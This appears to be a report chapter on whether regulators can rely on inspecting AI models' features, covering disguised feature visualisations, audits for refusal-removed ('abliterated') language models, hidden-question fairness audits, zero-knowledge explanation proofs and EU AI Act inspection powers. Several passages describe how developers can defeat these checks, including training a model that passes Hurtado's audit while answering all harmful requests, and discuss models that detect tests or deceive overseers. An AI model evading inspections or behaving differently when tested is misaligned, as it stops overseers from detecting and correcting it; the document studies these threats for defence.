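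The check also works the other way round. Bareeva and colleagues changed the synthetic images, and they suggest that inspectors look at the top photographs to detect this. To find out how well the photographs survive the disguise, they compared each feature's top 100 test photographs before and after it, using the Jaccard measure:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This is the number of photographs on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. It is 1 if the lists contain the same photographs and 0 if they have none in common. For two lists of 100 that share $k$ photographs, it equals $k/(200-k)$.

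The rifle feature disguised as a penguin scored 0.84, which means that about 91 of the 100 photographs stayed on the list. The wolf spider unit disguised as a Dalmatian scored 0.56, which means that about 72 stayed, rather than 56.

An inspector who has only the altered network can't calculate these scores, but can compare a feature's visualisation with the photographs that activate it most. The rifle feature's visualisation shows a penguin, but none of its top 100 photographs does. The spider unit is less clear-cut, because the photograph that activated it most did show a Dalmatian. An inspector who looked only at that photograph would think it confirmed the false visualisation, so it is better to look at more than one.

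The top photographs stay the same because the developer wants the network to keep processing photographs as before. A developer who also changes the top photographs risks changing what the unit does. But the goldfish experiment showed that the top photographs can change while most of a unit's ranking stays in place, and a later study by Nanfack and colleagues changed both kinds of picture at once, so agreement between the two is weak evidence against manipulation.

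Disagreement between the photographs and the synthetic image doesn't prove tampering either. If an ordinary unit responds to several unrelated things, the photographs might show one of them while the synthetic image shows another. The Jaccard scores don't measure how often this would cause a false alarm. Bareeva and colleagues say their check relies on labelled test photographs and may work less well on photographs unlike those the network learned from.

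### Following a picture through the network

Geirhos and colleagues test whether a network processes a visualisation the same way it processes photographs. They got the idea from a network they had altered to send photographs and synthetic images along different paths. If a visualisation for "cat" accurately shows what the network detects in cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do, in the earlier layers as well as the last.

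For each layer, the tester records how strongly two images activate the units and calculates Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both images put the units in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The test needs three averages. Let $r_{\text{same}}$ be the average for two photographs of the same category, $r_{\text{diff}}$ the average for photographs of different categories, and $r_{\text{vis}}$ the average for a photograph and the visualisation of its category. The score is

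$$\frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

If the three averages are 0.24 for the visualisation, 0.6 for the same category and 0.2 for different categories, the score is 0.1. This means the layer's response to the cat visualisation is only slightly more cat-like than its response to a photograph of an aeroplane.

On this scale, the unmodified Inception-V1 scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of its layers. Geirhos and colleagues got the same result with two other similarity measures. They tested last-layer units because the correct category for each is known.

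The test is a poor way to detect tampering because an untampered network fails it in most layers. It might work better in the last third of the layers, where untampered visualisations score higher. If a unit that responds to feathers had a visualisation showing a donut, it should score low there, because the network would process the picture as a donut. But an inspector could spot that mismatch more easily by looking at the photographs that activate the unit most.

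Passing the test also proves little. Geirhos and colleagues compare the test to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but can't show that a patient is healthy. They recommend using visualisations to come up with ideas about a network and other methods to confirm them.

### Choosing the data, the starting points and the dictionary

A developer can tailor a disguise more precisely if they know which photographs, random numbers and settings the inspector will use. The inspector can make this harder by choosing them independently, but some disguises still work. In the AlexNet experiments, using new photographs brought back some of the original top images, but the planted goldfish mostly still appeared.

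New random starting points are even less effective against the disguise by Bareeva and colleagues. They ran the visualisation program 100 times from independent starts. The rifle feature's pictures had an average similarity of 0.88 to the penguin photograph, with a standard deviation of only 0.02, so nearly every run would have misled the inspector in the same way.

The developer in Bareeva and colleagues' scenario doesn't need to know the exact starting point, only the region where starting points usually fall. Their proof that the visualisation program reaches the false picture covers starts inside that region, so an inspector might do better to start somewhere unusual than to repeat the usual procedure many times. This won't defeat every disguise, since one of Geirhos and colleagues' methods also worked when the program started from a photograph. Changing the program may not be enough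 either, because Bareeva and colleagues report preliminary evidence that their disguise also works on MACO, a newer visualisation method.

An inspector of a language model can train a sparse autoencoder on private text instead of accepting one from the developer. This rules out a tampered dictionary like those made by Ahlers and colleagues. It also makes the dictionary harder for the developer to predict, since chance affects which features it contains. The inspector can train several and look for features that recur, but a hidden behaviour may depend on a rare feature that does not recur.

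An inspector can also test what a feature does instead of relying on its picture. In the weapon detector, the disguised feature is a direction $v$ in the encoder's internal activity $h$. The inspector can remove the part of the activity that lies along this direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

For example, if $h = (4,1)$ and $v = (2,0)$, the result is $(0,1)$. The inspector would do this for a range of photographs and see which decisions change. If removing the "penguin" feature affected decisions about rifles but not about penguins, the label would be wrong.

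Bareeva and colleagues did not report such a test. It would measure whether the feature still does its old job, which the developer can't easily give up because the disguise is useful only if the feature keeps doing it. The inspector would need some photographs of rifles, which the feature's top-activating images would supply.

The test can still miss an important feature, because other parts of the network may take over when the inspector removes it. Removing a feature can also put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Changing one attribute at a time caused a similar problem with the lender's model, because it produced applicants who didn't exist.

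### Comparing with a trusted copy

An inspector with an earlier copy of a model can look for signs of what someone changed. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tried this on language models altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. Such versions appear online within days of the release of a major open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The audit compares a suspect model with a reference, usually the model it came from, and combines two measurements.

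The first uses the model's internal activity. Harmful and harmless requests normally produce different activity along a direction linked to refusal, and the size of this difference is the model's gap. The measurement is the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\text{gap in the suspect model}}{\text{gap in the reference}},$$

which is near 1 if the model's refusal mechanism is intact and falls towards 0 as someone removes it.

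The second looks at the difference between the two models' weights. Any such difference is a sum of independent patterns with strengths $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, starting with the strongest. The measurement is the share that belongs to the strongest pattern:

$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

With strengths of 3, 1 and 1, the share is 9/11, or about 0.82. Removing refusal tends to change the weights in one dominant pattern, so a high value is suspicious. But some harmless changes also give high values, as does training a model to refuse more, so the audit also needs the other measurement.

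Hurtado tested the audit on 57 models that no longer refused and 37 with ordinary modifications. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the activity measurement and 0.90 for the weight measurement alone. At the best threshold, the audit caught 53 of the 57 and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37. When Hurtado set the threshold without using models from the family under test, the audit caught 90% and wrongly flagged 11%.

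All of this depends on the reference model. Mistakenly using an earlier version of the same model as the reference lowered $E_1$ from 1.0 to 0.77 in one case, which was still high enough to detect the change. But when the declared reference was itself an altered model, the audit failed in both cases Hurtado tried.

If the gap is 10 in the original model and 1 in the suspect, the correct ratio is 0.1. But if the uploader names another altered model with a gap of 1.4 as the reference, the ratio rises to about 0.71. In Hurtado's two cases, the ratio was 0.69 and 0.73. An uploader who names the suspect model as its own reference gets a perfect ratio of 1 and no difference in weights.

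Hurtado therefore argues that inspectors should reject references chosen by the uploader and insist on signed or attested weights. A publisher can calculate a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to reproduce with a different file, and sign it with a private key. Anyone can then check that their copy matches the published one. Alternatively, with hardware attestation, the machines that train a model produce a verifiable record of where its weights came from.

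A signature proves who released a file, but not that the network in it is unaltered. That is enough when a company has modified somebody else's open-weight model, because the original publisher can sign the reference copy. It helps much less when a developer who is hiding something trained the model from scratch, because any earlier copies come from that same developer, who can sign an altered network as the reference. Hurtado suggests that inspectors could run the audit on the reference too, but did not test this.

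An audit with a good reference can also fail. Hurtado trained one small language model to pass the audit, and both measurements then looked normal. The model gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful requests in a held-out test, and it kept most of its abilities, scoring 58% instead of 59% on general knowledge and 51% instead of 57% on school mathematics. This is a single example from one model family, but it shows that a developer with the weights can train a model to pass this audit too.

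Comparing hashes would still have revealed that the weights were different. A hash check therefore works very well when the developer isn't supposed to change anything, for instance between an inspection and the model's release. It helps little when everyone expects the developer to retrain the model, because the inspector then has to judge whether the changes are harmless.

### Hiding the questions

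Some inspectors never receive a model's weights and can only ask for its decisions. In the fairness audit described earlier, a company that knew the questions could pass by changing very few answers. The protocol that Godinot and colleagues published in August 2026 makes this harder by hiding which answers the auditor will use.

The auditor and the company agree on a large set of cases. The company records its model's decision for every case and commits to the list, so that it can't change the answers later. The auditor then picks some cases at random, retrieves only those answers and calculates the gap between the two groups. The company doesn't find out which cases the auditor picked.

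This works through private information retrieval, a way of reading one entry in a database without its owner learning which one. Suppose the company's answers are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends them. The company multiplies each by its own answer and adds up the results:

$$1\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 0 + 1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0 = 1$$

The encryption lets the company do this without decrypting anything, so it returns an encrypted 1 and never sees which position the auditor chose. In Godinot and colleagues' tests, this took about 0.12 seconds on a database of about a gigabyte.

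Even if the auditor hides its questions, the company could answer the whole list with a fairer model than the one customers use. To catch this, the auditor includes some questions whose real answers it already has, perhaps from asking them earlier through the company's public service. This resembles the road tests that exposed Volkswagen.

Suppose the company falsifies $m$ of its $N$ answers and the auditor has $k$ check questions. If $q$ is the probability that the company fails to recognise a check question, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

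$$1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{N}\right)^k.$$

Godinot and colleagues calculated this for companies that want to hide half of the gap between two groups. The table gives some of their results for 50 check questions, both when the company knows which questions the auditor will use and when it doesn't. In both cases the auditor uses half of the full set of answers.

| Data and groups compared | False answers, questions known | False answers, questions hidden | Chance of detection, questions known | Chance of detection, questions hidden |
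|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card customers, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The protocol barely helps with the hate speech data. The smaller language group makes up only about 8% of the cases and the gap is under one percentage point, so the company needs to falsify few answers.

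The figures for hidden questions also seem too favourable to the auditor, because they assume that the company removes the whole gap. The company needs to remove only half, plus some margin in case the auditor's random sample shows a larger gap than the full set does. Godinot and colleagues' theorem gives a number of false answers that is enough to pass with a chosen probability, but not the smallest such number. In every setting they tested, the theorem's safety margin is larger than the permitted gap, so the counts in the table correspond to removing the whole gap.

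A less cautious company could stop after fewer false answers. For race in the COMPAS data, a standard normal approximation suggests that about 94 false answers would give it an 80% chance of passing. The check questions would then catch the company about 75% of the time. That is better for the auditor than the 68% catch rate when the company knows the questions, but well short of 90%.

The company and the auditor also both know the full set of cases. The company could treat the two groups equally within that set and unequally everywhere else, so the set has to resemble the company's real customers. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger design in which the auditor sends encrypted cases for the model itself to process. This would remove the need for a shared set, but they consider it too slow and restrictive for now.

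The protocol tests only a network's decisions. A network with misleading feature visualizations could pass without cheating, because a developer can disguise a feature without making the decisions less fair.

### Proving that an explanation is genuine

A customer who receives an explanation of a bank's decision usually can't check it, because the bank keeps its model secret. The bank could decide with one model and explain with another, or rerun LIME until it gets a convenient result. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify that a calculation on secret data is correct without seeing the data.

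The bank first publishes a commitment to its model, a string that fixes the weights without disclosing them. Each customer then gets a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof. If the proof is valid, the committed model produced the decision, and the bank ran LIME correctly on that model.

LIME relies on random synthetic records, so the proof also has to stop the bank from choosing convenient ones. The bank commits to a secret number $r_p$ in advance, and the customer then sends another number $r_v$ with their application. The sum of the two determines the synthetic records, and the bank can't aim for a particular result because it chose its number first. For example, suppose the numbers run from 0 to 99. If the bank committed to 37 and received 85, the total is 122, and the bank has to use the last two digits, 22.

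Repeating all of LIME's calculations inside a proof would be slow. LIME looks for weights $w$ that make a total error $\ell(w)$ as small as possible, and it is easier to check that a solution is good than to find it again. The bank therefore finds the solution first and includes extra numbers $u$ and $v$ among the secret inputs to the proof. These numbers give a lower limit $g(u,v)$ on the error of any solution. If $w^*$ is the best solution, then

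$$\ell(w) - \ell(w^*) \leq \ell(w) - g(u,v).$$

If the bank's explanation has an error of 5.02 and the lower limit is 5.00, no other explanation could reduce the error by more than 0.02. A valid proof assures the customer that this difference is small enough without revealing $u$ or $v$.

With the standard versions of LIME, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units each, and converting their weights into a form the proof software could handle reduced their accuracy by about one percentage point. A variant of LIME that first searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision took nearly five minutes per proof.

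The proof guarantees that LIME produced the explanation from this model, but not that the explanation describes the model accurately. The disguised models that Slack and colleagues built would pass, because LIME gives misleading explanations of them even when the bank runs it correctly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank can train a model so that its explanations look harmless. The bank may also set some of LIME's options, as long as it commits to them beforehand, so someone still has to check that those options are reasonable.

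An inspector who has the weights gains little from such a proof, because they can run LIME themselves. The proof is most useful to customers and to auditors with black-box access, who would otherwise have to trust the bank about which model it used.

Yadav and colleagues point to zero-knowledge proofs of training, which other researchers have developed, as a way to deal with models built to mislead. A bank could use one to show that its committed model came from an agreed training procedure, with no added step that rewards misleading explanations. Such a proof would not by itself rule out the backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues, in which a dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. To prevent those, the trainer would also have to give up control of the random numbers, perhaps by combining a secret number with one from the inspector,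 as the bank and the customer do for LIME.

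## Should a regulator rely on inspecting a model's features?

A regulator has good reason to inspect a model's features, because the regulator can use any suspicious features to decide what to test next. But it shouldn't approve a model just because the inspection found nothing. The strength of that evidence depends on the method's chance of catching a developer who prepared for the inspection, and nobody seems to have measured that chance well.

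### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act gives different people different rights to learn how a system works. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Recital 72, in the Act's preamble, adds that the design should let deployers understand how the system works. High-risk systems include software for hiring, education and some law enforcement, and safety components of products that EU law already regulates.

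These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus, and Article 13 now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes.

It's unclear how much a deployer must be able to interpret. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues found that the draft Act didn't specify what interpretability meant technically. They thought it probably required transparency about how a system works overall, but not explanations in the computer scientist's sense. The final Article 13 still refers to interpreting the output, so the question seems to remain open.

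Article 86 gives a separate right to people seriously affected by a decision in which a deployer relied on a high-risk system. They can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected loan applicant, for example, would ask the bank. Before the July amendments, this right was due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. But as Bordt and colleagues point out, it mentions "an explanation" only in a recital, and recitals aren't binding in the way articles are.

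None of this gives an inspector access to a network's weights. The Commission can get them through another power, which covers only general-purpose models such as the language models behind chatbots. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluate a model if the provider's information doesn't settle whether the model complies with the law. The AI Office can also use this power to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union.

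The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything that the provider's own employees can use.

These terms would remove several of the advantages a developer usually has when hiding something. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging, so the provider wouldn't see which inputs or features the inspectors studied. Access to the hosting infrastructure could help the inspectors check that they have the same model customers use. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

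The provider still gets notice, because the request must state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline. The list of what the Commission can access also doesn't mention earlier versions of the model, which an inspector would need in order to see what someone changed. The list isn't exhaustive, though, so the Commission could presumably ask for them.

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's terms of access mention features, circuits or any interpretability method. The Commission may study a model's features if that suits the evaluation, but these provisions don't require feature-level evidence for a model to pass.

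### Developers who inspect their own models

For now, developers produce much of this evidence about their own models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reported that developers did most evaluations of proprietary and unreleased models themselves and chose which methods and results to disclose.

For example, Anthropic studied evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, in a version of Claude Sonnet. This ability makes behavioural tests less trustworthy, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that simple steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, worked better than more complex methods. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, drew a lesson from this for his own team,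 which has given up trying to understand models completely and now prefers methods that it can check on concrete tasks.

Inside a company, this kind of work is cooperative in Bordt and colleagues' sense. If the company publishes the result to reassure a regulator, the setting becomes adversarial even though the experiment is the same, and the regulator has to ask which other experiments the company ran.

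Suppose a model hides a function, and the developer tries five methods that each miss it half the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least one method misses it is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{31}{32} \approx 97\%.$$

A developer who can choose which result to publish will therefore almost always have one that shows no problem. This can happen without tampering or even dishonesty, since a team may sincerely believe that the methods that flagged a problem were wrong.

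A regulator could reduce the problem by making developers name their methods in advance and report every result. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used.

### What behavioural tests leave out

The argument for looking inside a model begins with how few inputs anyone can test. If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of requests, the chance that $n$ random requests reveal no failure is

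$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a model fails on 0.03% of requests, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 5% chance of finding no failures. An inspector who sees none can't confidently rule out that rate, which would mean 3,000 failures a day for a service that answers ten million requests a day. The calculation also understates the chance of missing failures, because it assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use and that failures occur at random. A developer who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that nobody would type by accident.

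Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access gives inspectors several ways around this. They can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, including apparent nonsense that a human tester would never try. They can change the model's internal activity directly, which may expose a harmful behaviour even if they can't find an input that triggers it. They can also retrain a copy to see whether an ability that seemed to be missing comes back easily. And they can study the model separately from the filters around it, whereas someone who only sends queries sees the combined result.

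Most of these techniques use a model's internals without requiring anyone to say what a feature means, so there is a stronger case for giving a regulator the weights than for trusting a description of the features. In the audits with planted behaviours, tools that interpret internal activity also often helped less than carefully designed questions.

Casper and colleagues give an example where inspecting a model's internals might provide evidence that tests can't. Suppose an inspector worries that a chatbot will flatter its users' politics. Tests can only provide examples in which it didn't. But the inspector could also train a classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence than any list of good answers, because a model that doesn't represent the difference can't act on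 it.

An inspector would rarely see a classifier fail to find a user's politics in a capable chatbot's internal representations. If the user has just stated their politics, the model needs to represent that statement to answer a simple question about it, so the classifier would succeed whether or not the model flatters anyone. If the classifier did fail, the inspector would have to consider whether it was too simple to find the information or whether the developer had trained the model to defeat classifiers of that type.

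### Is it enough to test the finished system?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box audits work on any kind of model and require little from the company. The paper also claims that their results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. Inspecting features offers no such guarantee, because a correct description of a feature may still lead to a wrong prediction about the model's answers.

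The guarantee assumes that the company gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else. This may be false, as Godinot and colleagues point out for fairness audits. A regulator can check by comparing the auditor's answers with answers collected through the public service, but not before the model has users, when a regulator might most want to intervene.

Companies also object that white-box audits could leak their models. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues, who quote this claim, call it unsubstantiated and describe several ways to protect a model during an audit. A company could keep the weights on its own servers and run the auditors' programs there, or invite auditors to work in a secure room on its premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts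 and penalties could deter leaks, much as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

Some of these protections would give a concealing developer more control. If the inspector's program runs on the company's servers, the company can see the program and could return false numbers. Casper and colleagues mention an arrangement in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and the company then runs them on the real one. This protects the weights well, but it lets the company study every test before returning results. A secure room with equipment the inspector controls would be better for detecting concealment, though it would cost more and take longer.

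### What a developer risks by faking the evidence

A developer who wants to mislead an inspector has to guess which tools the inspector will use, since a disguise built for one method may fail against another. Hiding from each extra method takes more work and adds to the risk of damaging the model's performance. A regulator that changes its methods from one inspection to the next can make concealment harder even if no single method is very good.

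Providers that give the AI Office incomplete or misleading information also face fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission's implementing regulation requires providers responding to preliminary findings to send information that is correct, complete and not misleading. It also allows the Commission to reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information.

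It's less clear how these rules would apply to a developer who submits accurate documents and an altered network. The network's weights are real, and the inspector's own program produces any misleading picture. A regulator could argue that the alteration breaks the rule against technical constraints that materially impede an evaluation, but the text doesn't explicitly cover this case.

The regulator might also struggle to prove intent, because a developer could blame an odd feature on ordinary training. Volkswagen couldn't make that excuse for software that detected emissions tests. The threat of punishment probably deters some developers, but a regulator can't treat it as evidence that a particular model is genuine.

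### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt and colleagues think explanations fail in adversarial settings for reasons that better laws won't remove. People want explanations partly so they can trust a decision and partly so they can contest it or do better next time, and both uses require the explanation to be true.

People usually come to trust each other's explanations over time, by comparing what they are told with what happens. A person who expects to deal with us again also has a reason to be honest. A bank that sends a rejected customer one explanation has much less to lose by misleading them, since the customer usually can't test the explanation and may never return. The bank also chooses the method used to generate it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations produced this way are pointless in such settings, or even harmful. They cite a warning by the legal scholars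 Edwards and Veale that a right to explanation could create a "transparency fallacy", in which companies appear to comply but the people affected gain nothing.

This is a serious problem for Article 86, under which the deployer who made the decision also explains it. It is less of a problem for Article 92, because the Commission can choose its own methods and apply them to the weights. A company that releases new models every year also deals with the same regulator repeatedly, so it has more reason to protect its reputation than a bank has with a single customer.

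Bordt and colleagues could still reply that a complicated model usually has no single correct explanation. Taking the choice of method away from the company stops it from picking a convenient explanation, but doesn't give the regulator a true one. However, their technical argument is about explanations of single decisions made from tables of data, and a regulator may have a narrower question, such as whether a model approves an application when it contains a certain phrase. That question has a definite answer, and a feature might help someone find the phrase.

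They also say that a regulator who wants to leave companies no discretion would have to forbid black-box models and allow only models simple enough to read directly. This might do little harm for loan decisions based on a dozen facts, but it would amount to a ban on language models, at least with present technology.

### Can inspection rule out deception?

Much of this research is motivated by the hope that a model's internal computations are harder to fake than its answers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that looking inside models might let people systematically block all jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. At present, people can find jailbreaks only by trying them.

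Nanda used to hold a strong version of this view, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) he writes that current approaches, with or without interpretability, won't produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

He argues that people hold the two approaches to different standards. They correctly notice that a deceptive model could pass any behavioural test, but assume that inspecting its internals has no equally deep flaws. In fact, the tools make errors, and a model represents more features than it has units. It is also very hard to prove that something is absent, because it's unclear how much of a model someone would have to understand to be confident. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* makes the related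 objection that any account of a model short enough to read has to leave out rare cases, which can matter a great deal for safety.

Nanda writes about models that deceive people of their own accord, and he thinks these problems would remain even if models couldn't disguise their thoughts. A developer who deliberately alters the model adds to them. In the discussion below his post, Nanda says he would expect further training to make an interpretation out of date only after a large amount of it, provided that the developers "do not directly optimise for breaking the interpretability techniques". A developer trying to hide something would optimise for breaking them, so a regulator couldn't assume that last year's findings still hold after an update.

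One reader makes a good argument for inspection. Companies work hard to make their models sound friendly and honest, so what a model says about itself may reveal little. They usually do less to shape its internal activity, which may therefore be a better guide to a commercial model than to the models that researchers build for experiments. But if regulators started approving models based on their features, companies would have a reason to train those too, and the argument would weaken.

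Nanda still recommends using interpretability alongside other safeguards, because it can catch mistakes that they miss. He has also become enthusiastic about probes, which are simple classifiers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls them "really boring" but effective. But he says he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations.

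### What a clean report is worth

A regulator needs to know how much a clean report should change its mind. Let $p$ be the share of models that hide a function, $s$ the chance that an inspection catches one of them, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm on any other model. The share of models with clean reports that hide something is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose 500 of 10,000 models (5%) hide a function, and the false-alarm rate is also 5%. The table compares an inspection that catches 80% of hidden functions with one that catches only 10% because the developers prepared for it. All the numbers are invented.

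| | Inspection catches 80% | Inspection catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden functions caught | 400 | 50 |
| Hidden functions missed | 100 | 450 |
| False alarms | 475 | 475 |
| Correct clean reports | 9,025 | 9,025 |
| *Risk after a clean report* | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| *Risk after an alarm* | 46% | 9.5% |

Before the inspection, the risk for each model was 5%. A clean report cuts this to 1.1% if the inspection works well, but only to 4.7% if developers have learned to defeat it.

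The regulator sees the same clean report in both cases. If it approves models only when the risk is below 2%, it should approve the model in one case and not the other, but it can't tell from the report which case it is in. It has to learn the catch rate separately, by testing the inspection on models whose makers tried hard to beat it. If it used a catch rate from models whose makers didn't try, it would estimate the risk at 1.1% when the true figure might be closer to 4.7%.

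Some developers would hide their work better than others. If the inspection catches 80% of half the hidden functions and 10% of the other half, it catches 45% overall, and the risk after a clean report is about 3%. Most of the functions it misses would come from the developers who tried hardest to hide them, and these functions might well be the most dangerous.

### Finding something and finding nothing

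Concealment also makes alarms less informative, but they lose less than clean reports do. An alarm multiplies the odds that a model hides something by $s/f$, where $s$ is the catch rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, and a clean report multiplies them by $(1-s)/(1-f)$. Suppose $f$ is 5% and $s$ falls from 80% to 10%. The factor for a clean report rises from 0.21 to 0.95, so it barely changes the odds. The factor for an alarm falls from 16 to 2, so it still doubles them.

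An alarm also gives the regulator something to test. If an inspector finds a feature that responds to assault rifles and pushes a weapon detector towards "non-weapon", they can show the detector photographs of rifles. The result will usually settle whether the detector misses rifles, even for people who distrust the original method. After a clean report, the inspector has no such test to run, because they don't know what they might have missed. They can look at more of the model or try another method, but another clean report would have the same weakness.

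When developers conceal things well, the regulator has to investigate more alarms for each hidden function it finds. With the better inspection, it would investigate 875 alarms and find 400 hidden functions, or about one for every two investigations. With the weaker one, it would investigate 525 alarms and find 50, or about one in ten. Following up the alarms may still be worthwhile if an investigation takes a few days' work and the hidden function could do serious harm.

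### Three ways to use the evidence

The riskiest way for a regulator to use inspection is to approve any model whose features look harmless. Present methods miss things, and if approval depends on a single inspection, every developer with something to hide has a reason to prepare for it. Relying on the inspection would therefore probably reduce the share of harmful models it catches, so a method that was trustworthy as a research tool might not be trustworthy as a legal test.

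A regulator could instead weigh the inspection alongside behavioural tests, the developer's training records and other evidence. Suppose behavioural tests catch 60% of the hidden functions in the example and give false alarms 5% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to those of the inspection. The table shows the remaining risk for models that pass.

| What a model has to pass | Inspection catches 80% | Inspection catches 10% |
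|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Feature inspection only | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| Behavioural tests only | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Both | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Adding an inspection to the tests helps a lot if it works, and makes little difference if developers have defeated it. But replacing the tests with an inspection can be a bad mistake. If the inspection's catch rate is really 10%, a regulator that drops the tests because the features look clean raises the risk from 2.2% to 4.7%.

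The bottom row also depends on the two methods missing different hidden functions. If the tests miss every hidden function that the better inspection misses, the risk after passing both is 1.2% instead of 0.5%. That could easily happen if the same developer prepares for both methods. Nanda values interpretability partly because its mistakes may be unrelated to those of other methods, but a regulator should check this instead of assuming it. The regulator should also ask how much of the model the inspectors examined.

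The most cautious way for a regulator to use features is to treat them only as leads. Every model would go through the same behavioural tests, even if inspectors found nothing suspicious. If they did find something, the regulator would design further tests around it and base its decision on the results. Inspectors could use methods that are too unreliable to justify an approval, because a false lead would waste time but wouldn't get a dangerous model approved.

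This approach also makes a decision easier to defend. A company can dispute what a feature means, and may be right, since experts often disagree about it. A set of photographs in which its weapon detector misses every assault rifle would be much harder to dispute.
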